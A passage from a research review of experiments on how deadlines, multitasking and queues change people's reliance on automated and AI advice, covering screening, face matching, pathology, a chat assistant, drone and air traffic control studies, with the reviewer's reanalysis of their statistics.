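Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, even with the highly reliable aid, so the missing gain in the 85 per cent study was probably not due to the aid's quality alone. The experiments do not rule out the explanation about harsher deadlines, because 4.5 seconds is about as generous as five. People with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, which is the under-dependence that Rice's group thought a deadline could correct.

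The timing of the advice may matter because people who have already searched know how well the search went. They can rely on the advice if they ran out of time with half the bag unseen, or on what they saw if they searched all of it. People who see the advice first have to decide how much to trust it before they know whether they will need it.

Late advice might also have cancelled the harm because hurried people accepted more of it, both right and wrong. If the aid is accurate enough, researchers can't distinguish this from good judgement by overall accuracy alone. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in their summary of this research in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, say that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations.

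Experimenters who compare percentages of correct answers and report "no interaction" have usually tested whether a deadline lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points with and without the aid. A multiplier in a risk analysis works on proportions instead. If a good aid cuts the error rate from 12 to 4 per cent, and a deadline adds 6 points in either case, the experimenters would find no interaction. But the deadline multiplies errors by 1.5 without the aid, from 12 to 18 per cent, and by 2.5 with it, from 4 to 10 per cent. Even a result like the one for luggage therefore does not justify a single multiplier for time if the aid changes the basic error rate much.

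### Choosing vehicles and planning attacks

Searching a picture takes perception. Other experiments asked people to weigh up several pieces of information, which is harder to speed up.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people send uncrewed vehicles on missions. An aid recommended a vehicle, and people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes a version of the task in which a map shows the search area, two vehicles and the routes they would take. The vehicles can travel by air, land or water, and the person picks the better one for each mission.

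With a 12-second limit, people used the aid less accurately and felt a higher workload. Salatino and colleagues report that the hurried participants also detected fewer of the aid's mistakes, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that a deadline increases overreliance in particular. The limit was far longer than those in luggage screening, but 12 seconds, though ample for seeing a knife, may be short for comparing two vehicles.

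Tatasciore and Loft also varied the aid's transparency, meaning how much the display showed of the basis for its advice. Higher transparency made people use the aid more accurately, trust it more and find it more usable, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* puts the effect of transparency on accuracy in the group's earlier studies at 0.43 standard deviations, which it counts as small to medium.

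A designer can therefore expect some gain from showing the reasons for a recommendation, but shouldn't treat it as a replacement for time.

People can also decide how often to ask an aid for help. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), participants planned missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, and the experimenters changed the time requirements towards the end. Participants then called on the automation significantly more often, but did not significantly change their problem-solving strategies. The extra calls may reflect greater reliance, but they may equally have occurred because the plan needed more changes, since the time pressure and the new requirements came together.

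Salatino and colleagues extended the work of Rieger and Manzey and of Tatasciore and Loft to decisions with a moral side. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In a third kind, which they called moral, an attack might harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds for some decisions and 4 for others. They worked both with and without an AI system, which gave its recommendation after they had read the scenario.

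The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but the only effect they report on the decision to attack came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 95.8 per cent of the clearly justified cases, 1.8 per cent of the clearly wrong ones and 60.3 per cent of the moral ones.

This is weak evidence that time pressure left reliance unchanged. In the clear cases, nearly everyone made the same choice, so neither advice nor a deadline could change it much. In the moral cases, the percentage of attacks is the wrong measure of reliance. If the AI recommended an attack about as often as people chose one by themselves, a person who always obeyed it would attack about as often as a person who ignored it. The paper reports neither how often the AI was right nor how often people followed it. Its statistics on attacks also imply that the analysis included about 28 of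 the 36 participants.

The experiment did find an effect on how responsible people felt, which they rated from −100 to 100 after each decision. The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second limit and 70.8 with a 4-second limit, and in the moral scenarios the shorter limit lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3. Salatino and colleagues say this supports the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But the shorter limit lowered ratings by only about three points on a 200-point scale, and people may feel less responsible for a rushed decision simply because they had no chance to think it over.

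### Acceptance of right and of wrong advice

Few of these experiments separately count how often people accepted right and wrong advice. The last two columns of the table show the effect of the shorter time limit. "Probably" marks an effect inferred from overall performance, and a dash marks missing data.

| Study | Time allowed | Advice reliability | Acceptance of right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice |
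|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Keller (2009) | — | High | Probably rose | — |
| Rice and colleagues | — | High or low | Probably rose | Probably rose |
| *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* | — | 95% | Probably rose, and stayed high in a second session without a deadline | — |
| Tunstall and Rice | — | — | Probably rose, with less benefit for easy targets | — |
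| *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* | 5 or 10 seconds | 85% | No sign of greater reliance; not counted separately | No sign of greater reliance; not counted separately |
| Rieger and Manzey | 4.5 or 9 seconds | High or low | — | — |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 seconds | — | — | Rose |
| *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* | Requirements changed late in the mission | — | — | — |
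| Salatino and colleagues | 4 or 15 seconds | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

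## Deadline experiments with AI advice on judgements

In most of the screening and detection experiments, researchers recorded only the final decision. Researchers who ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice can count how often wrong advice overturns a right answer, and how often right advice corrects a wrong one, with and without a deadline. They also learn how much the deadline worsens people's unaided judgement, which matters because people whose own judgement is worse have reason to accept more advice.

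If people give their first answer seconds before they see the advice, they may be reluctant to change it. If they give it weeks before, they are less attached to it, but people often judge the same picture differently the second time, and researchers can mistake that change for an effect of the advice.

### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues had 129 participants judge 78 pairs of faces, 26 at each of three viewing times. After each pair disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and marked the answer as definite, probable or a guess. Seconds later, they saw a face recognition system's answer and gave a final one. The system was wrong about two of the pairs at each viewing time, and the experimenters told all participants that it was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

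People changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds, 17.0 per cent after five and 14.8 per cent after ten. Less accurate first answers explain most of the increase at shorter times. The published averages imply that first answers were wrong for about 37 per cent of pairs at two seconds and 32 per cent at ten. People given two seconds therefore had about 15 per cent more mistakes to correct than those given ten, and they switched about 20 per cent more often, so their willingness to follow the system can't have risen by much. Hua and colleagues give the same explanation.

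Switching answers improved people's accuracy overall. The system's answer raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points at the two-second deadline and 12 at the ten-second deadline, so the final scores were close, at 77.6 and 79.8 per cent. Both were far below the 92.3 per cent that people would have scored by accepting all the advice. Rejecting good advice lowered their scores much more than accepting bad advice did.

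When the system was wrong, accuracy fell from the first answer to the final one by 44.4 per cent with a two-second deadline, 45.3 per cent with five seconds and 31.1 per cent with ten. These falls are relative, so if 45 people in 100 were right at first, a fall of 44 per cent would leave 25 right. Hua and colleagues had predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's errors. The figures at two and ten seconds fit that prediction, but the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

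Each person saw only two wrong recommendations at each viewing time, too few to settle whether hurried people accept wrong advice more often than others. The results are compatible with no increase, and also with hurried people accepting it 1.4 times as often. An analyst who took "not significant" to mean "no effect" would choose a multiplier of 1, although the data point to a higher one.

Any experiment with a realistic aid shows people few wrong recommendations unless it runs many trials. In the face-matching experiment, the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, so each person saw only 2 wrong recommendations among the 26 pairs of faces at each viewing time. Showing them 20 would have taken 260 pairs at each viewing time. The experimenters could have made the system less accurate, but then people might have treated it differently.

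Hua and colleagues created the errors by reversing a real algorithm's answers on the pairs with the most ambiguous scores. These pairs may look ambiguous to people too, so some of the errors may have been too hard for most participants to catch.

People who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to switch. Those who had guessed moved to the system's answer in 30 per cent of cases when it was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. Those who had been definite did so in 6.7 per cent of cases either way. These percentages are only a rough measure because they include cases where the first answer already matched the system's, but they give little sign that people could tell good advice from bad. People saw only the word "same" or "different" and could not look at the faces again, so they had little to judge the advice by. The experiment therefore shows how far hurried people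 defer to advice they can't check, but not whether a deadline makes them skip a check that is still possible.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The people who matched faces were members of the public, but Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 professionals, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in images of stained tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour, with a minimum of 25 per cent for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that minimum, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

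The experts first estimated the percentage for 20 images on their own. Two weeks later they estimated it for the same images with the help of an AI model's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, which was the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but people could still enter an estimate late. This limit put real pressure on people, unlike some of the more generous limits in other experiments. The AI model was real, and its estimates were accurate for about half of the images and well off for many of the rest.

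Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of the 25 per cent line. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, experts crossed that line to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong estimate in 29 cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 38, or 7 per cent of all aided estimates. The share must be higher among cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include every case in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone.

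Of the 38 overturned estimates, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not change how often the AI misled the experts.

The AI helped on average. Without the countdown, the mean distance between the estimate and the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when experts had the AI, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But the 25 per cent line decides whether the test is reliable, and the AI moved more estimates to the wrong side of that line than to the right side. A hospital that judged the system by its average error would miss this.

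Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made mistakes worse rather than more frequent. The final figure was off by an average of 19.4 points in the 19 overturned estimates without a countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 with one. However, the individual errors varied so widely (standard deviations of 17 and 21 points) that chance alone could easily produce an eight-point gap between groups this small. Rosbach and colleagues report these figures descriptively, without a significance test.

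They have better evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight across all the images. They measured this as

weight = |final − own| / (|final − advice| + |final − own|)

where "own" is the expert's estimate from two weeks earlier. A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice and 1 that the expert adopted it. Someone who first said 30 per cent, saw the AI say 50 and settled on 40 gave it a weight of 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, and the difference was statistically significant.

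Part of this rise may come from people's estimates varying between rounds regardless of the advice. Suppose an expert says 30 per cent in the first round and 35 in the second, paying no attention to the AI's 50. The formula gives a weight of 0.25 for advice that had no effect. If estimates made in a hurry vary more, the weight will rise even if nobody relies more on the AI. A third round without advice would have shown how large this effect was.

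*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment, since the number of experts, the design and the reliance figures all match, so it is not a second piece of evidence about time pressure. It deals with confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever agrees with one's own view. In the cases that ended in error, experts gave more weight to the AI when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one, and they felt more confident.

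Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen this bias, but it seemed to weaken it. Without the countdown, for each extra point between the AI's estimate and the expert's own, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's. With the countdown, it was 0.56 points further. They suggest that hurried experts tended to accept the AI's estimate whether or not it agreed with theirs. This is much the same finding as the higher weight on the AI's estimate, because people who move further towards that estimate also end up closer to it.

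### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice can be a way to measure reliance or a feature of the aid itself. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether it protects hurried people from bad advice. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of puzzles, a second-best one in 20 per cent and a wrong one in 20 per cent. It also gave a short reason, which participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, some saw it only after answering, some got a random mixture of formats, and some had no AI.

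Half of the participants also saw two timers. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red at zero. Participants did not have to stop when a timer reached zero. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. The scores in the table give half a point for a second-best medicine, and the "bad advice" columns show how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

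| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Bad advice followed, no timers | Bad advice followed, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | — | — |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

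When people saw the AI's advice from the start, those under time pressure followed bad advice much more often, a statistically significant increase. Their scores barely fell because they also had good advice for most puzzles. They worked almost twice as fast, so they could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 16. Measuring only speed and total score would therefore miss most of the harm from the timers.

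People who had to answer before seeing the advice followed bad advice only marginally more often under the timers. They took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle than people who saw the advice at once, and scored about the same. Asking for an answer first therefore reduced overreliance under time pressure but took up some of the limited time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse accepting bad advice is than a delay.

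The averages hide differences between people. Those who often followed bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Among people under time pressure who got a mixture of formats, the half who relied most on the AI scored about 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The other half did well on hard puzzles with the advice in front of them, and worked faster that way. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a system could learn which group a user belongs to and choose the format accordingly, but they did not test this.

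A deadline can also apply to only one step of the decision. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, people answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues, cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it. Results also varied with the type of task.

If changing one's mind takes effort, the same deadline can push people towards AI advice or away from it, depending on whether they already have an answer of their own. Someone who does can keep it by doing nothing, so ignoring the advice is easiest when there is little time to reconsider. Someone without an answer can save the most time by taking the AI's.

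Hua and colleagues limited only the time for looking and let people reconsider for as long as they liked, which may help explain why people's willingness to switch changed so little. The timers in the alien puzzles covered both steps, with 20 seconds recommended for reconsidering, so they could have pushed people in both directions at once.

### A chat assistant and a 30-second limit

In all of these experiments, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, but chatbot users decide whether to ask for it. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this choice in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a paper from the Wharton School. They use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as distinct from deliberately using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task.

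Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily and the right one takes some thought. They could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation, so the model's own ability mattered little.

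In the first experiment, 359 people worked in a laboratory without a time limit. Those with the assistant consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. On those puzzles, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. People without the assistant solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while people with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one.

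The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how often the assistant misled people. Its wrong answer was the one that people often reach by themselves, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so many of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer without it. Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer before the advice, so they can't separate these people from those who were misled, but the comparison with the unaided group gives a better estimate. Faulty advice lowered the share of correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, a relative fall of 31 per cent. The face matching experiment had the same relative fall at ten seconds, though the two tasks have little else in common.

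The second experiment gave half of its 485 participants a deadline of 30 seconds for each puzzle, according to *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026). Everyone had the assistant except on one baseline puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected the limit to increase reliance by leaving less time for careful thought. They report that it reduced accuracy, that correct advice made up for some of the loss, and that faulty advice reduced accuracy with or without the limit.

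So wrong answers mislead hurried people, but not necessarily more than they mislead people with more time. Dolan reports that reliance "remained strong" under the limit, not that it rose. The thirty seconds had to cover reading the puzzle, typing a question and reading the reply. Such a short limit could lead some people to accept an answer without checking it and others not to open the chat at all, and the two effects would partly cancel out in an average.

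In a third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. The share who rejected faulty advice rose from 20 to 42 per cent. People therefore accepted much of the faulty advice because they lacked motivation or didn't know that the assistant made mistakes. The same people received both pay and feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

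### Urgency and self-confidence

A deadline might also affect reliance indirectly, by making people doubt themselves. Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, had 30 students play Pac-Man with an AI agent. The agent controlled the game and asked the students for advice about every 50 steps, so here the students advised the AI. In one round, they had five seconds to answer before the agent ignored them, and in the other they had no time limit. Half did the timed round first.

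Afterwards, 8 of the 15 students who had started with the hurried round agreed that their self-confidence had fallen, compared with none of the 15 who had started without a time limit. Eleven students in the first group and ten in the second said that they trusted the agent.

All the students had worked under both conditions before filling in the questionnaire, so the result is about the order of the conditions. Those who first had time to get used to the agent did not seem to mind being hurried later. Shajari and colleagues did not measure whether the students followed advice, and they measured self-confidence with a simple agree-or-disagree item. But in the face matching experiment, people who were unsure of their own answer were the most likely to switch to the system's. If early time pressure leaves people doubting themselves, they may defer more to an aid later, even when they are not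 hurried. None of the researchers tested this directly.

### Where the results agree and where they clash

Three of the experiments measured performance with and without advice, under both kinds of time limit. The table shows how many times larger the errors were under the shorter limit, calculated from the published averages. Error means the average distance from the true percentage for the pathologists, and points lost for the alien puzzles. The last column compares how often people followed wrong advice.

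| Study | Errors without advice | Errors with advice | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, 2 against 10 seconds | × 1.15 | × 1.11 | × 1.4 (not significant) |
| Rosbach and colleagues, countdown or none | × 1.13 | × 1.04 | × 1.0 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice with the puzzle | × 1.44 | × 1.13 | × 1.4 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice after own answer | × 1.44 | × 1.14 | × 1.2 (marginal) |

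In every row, the deadline increased errors less when people had advice. In luggage screening, by contrast, it did about as much harm with the aid as without it. The difference is small for the face pairs and the pathologists, and among the pathologists it could easily be due to chance. The group without AI in the alien experiment was also small, so its figure of 1.44 is rough. But all three results fit the idea that an aid protects people from some of the harm of a deadline, because the deadline does not make the aid worse. The experiment with the chat assistant also fits this idea when the advice was correct.

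The experiments disagree about the last column, which matters most for safety. One reason may be that people saw different numbers of wrong recommendations. A hurried participant in the alien experiment could see about a dozen wrong or second-best ones, compared with two for someone who saw faces for two seconds. Swaroop and colleagues therefore had a much better chance of detecting an increase.

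They also used a broader definition, counting every answer that matched the AI's bad advice, including those that people would have reached by themselves. Rosbach and colleagues counted only reversals of a right answer. People make more mistakes of their own in a hurry, and some will match the AI's by coincidence. With five medicines to choose from, though, coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 41 to 59 per cent.

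The measured effect of a deadline may also depend on whether the same people work with and without it. In an earlier version of the alien experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. With the advice in front of them, they followed bad advice in 51 per cent of cases without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with timers kept working the same way after the timers were gone, as the students who searched drone images did in 2010. They therefore used separate groups in the larger experiment. The people who matched faces and the pathologists all worked both with and without time pressure, so habits from the hurried trials may have carried over to the unhurried ones and made the measured effect smaller.

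## Experiments on workload, multitasking and stress

People can also stop checking an aid because they are busy with something else or feel threatened, even without a time limit. Most experiments on workload come from aviation and drone control, where one person handles several tasks at once with help from automation. The aid often does part of the job by itself and the person has to notice when it fails, so the typical mistake is an omission error.

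### Watching automation with one task or three

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel and were responsible for a set of systems monitored by automation. The automation detected some malfunctions but missed others, which participants had to catch.

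For some people, the share of malfunctions that the automation detected stayed the same, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had a constant detection rate caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation had a changing one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

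Participants in this experiment had no deadline for each decision, so the result fits the idea that another task can take attention away from checking. But Neville Moray's point about rare checks applies here too, because busy people may have had good reason to watch the instruments less.

Suppose something goes wrong every two minutes, each problem is visible for ten seconds, and a glance at the instruments takes one second. To catch every problem, a person has to glance at the instruments every ten seconds. Automation that detects 90 per cent of the problems misses one every 20 minutes, so the person makes 120 glances for each missed problem they catch. If it detects only half, the person makes 24. Someone with nothing else to do can easily make 120 glances, but someone who is also steering loses a second of steering each time and may reasonably accept some missed problems instead.

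These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why a second task matters and why it should matter most with a good aid. By the same reasoning, though, people whose automation switched between good and bad should have watched about as closely as the average of the other two groups, and they did much better. Perhaps seeing the automation get worse reminded them that it could fail.

The 20-minute delay also matters for turning such results into an error rate. A five- or ten-minute experiment could miss the harm multitasking does to monitoring, because people have not yet had time to become complacent.

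### False alarms and missed problems

A busy person responds differently to an aid that raises too many alarms than to one that raises too few. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, studied this in two experiments where people steered a simulated drone through a mission while searching for targets and monitoring the drone's systems. In the paper, *compliance* means acting on an alert, and *reliance* has the narrow sense of taking no precautions when there is no alert.

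False alarms made people act on fewer alerts, while missed problems made them less willing to trust the aid when it was silent. The two effects were fairly independent, so a single measure of how much people use an aid can fail to distinguish two habits that change for different reasons.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used a similar simulation and recorded where the pilots looked. One group had no aid, another had an aid that was always right, and two had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time, one set to give more false alerts and the other more misses. All the pilots had to complete the mission while watching the ground, which kept their workload high.

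The two faulty aids were equally reliable but harmed performance in different ways. With the aid that raised false alerts, pilots did worse at monitoring the drone's systems, the task it was meant to support. With the aid that missed problems, they checked the system readings more often and did worse at their other tasks. An analyst who counted only monitoring errors would conclude that the second aid did less harm, because much of the harm was to flying and searching for targets.

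Every group worked under the same high workload, so this comparison shows how an imperfect aid affects busy people but cannot show the effect of workload itself. It also suggests that busy people do not simply stop checking. When the aid had missed problems, they checked more and spent less time on something else.

People don't always depend more on automation as a long session goes on. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied people supervising several drones on surveillance missions and found that dependence on the automation fell over time on one of the tasks. They describe this work as multitasking with a low workload, which tires people in a different way from overload. Someone with several tasks can still have too little to do, so experiments that compare one task with three don't necessarily compare an idle person with an overloaded one.

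### A distrusted aid and a heavier load

Busy people may use an aid that they do not trust. Daly (2002) tested this in a simulated military command post for a US Air Force master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*. To study what happens when an enemy may have tampered with the data, he varied how far people could trust the system and how much work they had. He published an article on task load and trust with David Biros and Gregg Gunsch in 2004.

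People who trusted the system more also used it more, as earlier research had found. The results suggested that a heavier task load weakened this link. Daly had predicted such an effect for people with little trust in the system, who might use it anyway because they had no time to do the work another way.

A weaker link between trust and use could also have a less worrying cause. Suppose that, with little to do, people who trust the system use it for 80 per cent of their decisions and people who distrust it use it for 40 per cent. If a heavy load raises the second figure to 65 per cent, the link weakens because people accept advice that they suspect is wrong. The link would weaken by the same amount if the load instead lowered the first figure to 55 per cent, because people stopped using a system that they trust. Only the first change would be a sign of overreliance, and we cannot tell from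 the strength of the link which one occurred.

Daly cites one result that favours the first explanation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 1996 that people used automated aids more as unreliable information became harder to verify, whatever the level of reliability. That experiment made the check itself harder, as the difficult mazes did in the work of Vasconcelos and colleagues. Extra work on other tasks makes it harder to spare the effort for checking, but it also makes people less likely to notice that they should check.

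### Seventeen army aviators

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a program derived from NASA's multitasking simulator, in which they simultaneously monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance on a task fell below a threshold.

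The automation was set to be accurate 70 per cent of the time in two of the trials and 90 per cent in the other two. The aviators used it about equally at both accuracy levels, and also under two different sequences of easy and hard periods.

Neither null result is strong evidence that there was no effect. The study had only 17 aviators, and five-minute trials gave them little chance to learn which version of the automation they had. The researchers created the difference in reliability partly by changing how quickly the automation responded, which people might not notice while doing three other things. The difference in workload was also small. The difficulty settings ran 3, 9, 6, 9, 3 in one sequence and 9, 3, 9, 6, 9 in the other, so both moved between easy and hard work throughout. If the periods were equally long, the averages were 6 and 7.2.

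The aviators' own workload ratings gave a clearer result. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher, and their ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed it and 15.9 when they did not. This is a correlation, and the prompts appeared only when someone was doing badly, which probably makes a person feel busier and gives them more reason to accept help. The experiment cannot show whether the same person would have accepted a bad suggestion.

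When the aviators handed over tasks without a prompt, they handed over resource management in 87 per cent of trials and tracking in 75 per cent, but communications in only 37 per cent and system monitoring in 35 per cent. They mostly kept system monitoring for themselves, though people in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues did it badly when they shared it with automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that people are more inclined to hand over tasks that need continuous attention or adjustment.

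Each extra 10 per cent of the time that the aviators used automation raised their scores by about one point, but using it more did not make them feel less busy. Questionnaires about trust did not predict who would use automation. If automation doesn't make people feel less busy, a designer can't assume that adding it will free the attention people need to check it.

### A queue of customers

In these experiments, people had several jobs at once, whereas a queue gives them more of the same job. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, report a laboratory experiment in which participants made recommendations to customers who arrived at a faster or slower rate. Participants had a better algorithm, a worse one or none. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency*.

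Snyder and colleagues separated whether people follow advice from how quickly they follow it, two choices that most experiments combine. Both a heavier load and a better algorithm made people more willing to follow advice. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better algorithm made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations.

People would have gained by working faster in every condition, but those who received advice took less time than the group without an algorithm only when the load was high and the algorithm was the better one. In the other conditions, the time they spent thinking about whether to take the advice used up the time that the algorithm might have saved. With a high load and the better algorithm, they worked especially fast towards the end, as they increasingly accepted the algorithm's answer by default.

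If five people are waiting, ten seconds spent deliberating over the customer at the counter add 50 seconds to their total waiting time. Each second therefore matters more than when only that customer is delayed, as for the border officer, and people should respond to a queue by checking less. The participants did check less, but most did not cut back as much as would have been best for them.

Snyder told the university that people have to trust an algorithm before they will take its advice quickly, and that building this trust takes time. If so, a queue may barely affect how much people check a new aid's advice on the first day, but could stop them checking it after a few months. A laboratory session can show the start of this change, but not how far it goes. The speeding up also happened with the better algorithm, where accepting advice by default does the least harm.

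The variable that Snyder and colleagues call system load is closer to a deadline than to a second task. Participants had only one job, which they did under growing pressure to hurry.

### Prescribing with interruptions and harder cases

The clearest null results for workload come from electronic prescribing. In the experiment where participants missed more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert, the researchers also varied the complexity of the task and whether participants were interrupted. Neither affected automation bias. Faulty software did substantial harm in every comparison, raising omission errors by 24.5 to 33.3 per cent, and participants made commission errors at rates of 51.7 to 65.8 per cent.

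Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi later analysed how much participants in this experiment checked. People with the software spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information they needed for checking than people without it. When the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. A separate analysis of the experiment did not find that high cognitive load, meaning that people had to think hard, caused automation bias.

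So having an aid can be enough to make people check less, even if harder tasks and interruptions do not make them do any worse. The flight simulation may have given a different result because a warning light can go out before the pilot looks back at it. A prescription stays on the screen until the prescriber signs it, so they can still check it after an interruption. A continuous second task, such as steering, also competes for attention the whole time, while an interruption ends.

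Multitasking should therefore matter most in tasks where the evidence disappears. The border officer's task is an intermediate case, because the passport photograph stays on the desk but the traveller will walk on as soon as the officer lets them.

### Missed conflicts in simulated air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, examined how changes in a person's workload affect their ability to catch an aid's mistakes. The participants were 204 undergraduates, not professional controllers. In three half-hour scenarios, they accepted aircraft into a sector of airspace, handed them off as they left, and kept them from coming too close to each other.

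Half the students had automation that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft to a higher altitude. The rest had automation that highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and they had to decide whether each pair would conflict. Both kinds of automation dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and gave no help with the other six.

The simulation paused every three minutes, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers compared each student's ratings before a failure with that student's average, which removes lasting differences between people, such as a tendency to give high ratings.

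In a logistic model, for each point that workload rose above a person's own average, their odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed were 1.75 times lower. The change in percentage terms depends on how well people do to begin with, and the table shows what a one-point rise would do at three starting levels.

| Missed conflicts resolved at usual workload | Resolved one point above usual workload | Failures multiplied by |
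|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 57% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 84% | 1.6 |

The same change in workload therefore gives a larger multiplier for people who rarely fail. An analyst who measured the multiplier in novices who often fail and applied it to experts could underestimate the experts' multiplier, even if the underlying effect were the same in both groups.

The multiplier also applies only to cases where the automation fails. If automation resolves 80 per cent of conflicts by itself and a person normally catches 70 per cent of the rest, 6 per cent of all conflicts go unresolved, and one more point of workload raises this to about 8.6 per cent. If the automation resolved 95 per cent, the figures would be 1.5 and 2.1 per cent. The proportional increase is the same, but only a quarter as many additional conflicts go unresolved.

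Griffiths and colleagues found no good evidence that the effect of workload differed between the two kinds of automation. The estimated effect was 2.02 for students whose aid highlighted aircraft and 1.51 for those whose aid resolved conflicts, but allowing for a difference did not improve the model. Students whose automation acted by itself took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. They may have been watching the aircraft less closely, though the experiment did not measure this.

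People did worse when they were busier than usual for them, but those with a higher workload than others did not do worse overall. A person who always reports a high workload may therefore be coping well. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026), which also uses simulated air traffic control, examines whether people with greater multitasking ability handle imperfect automation better.

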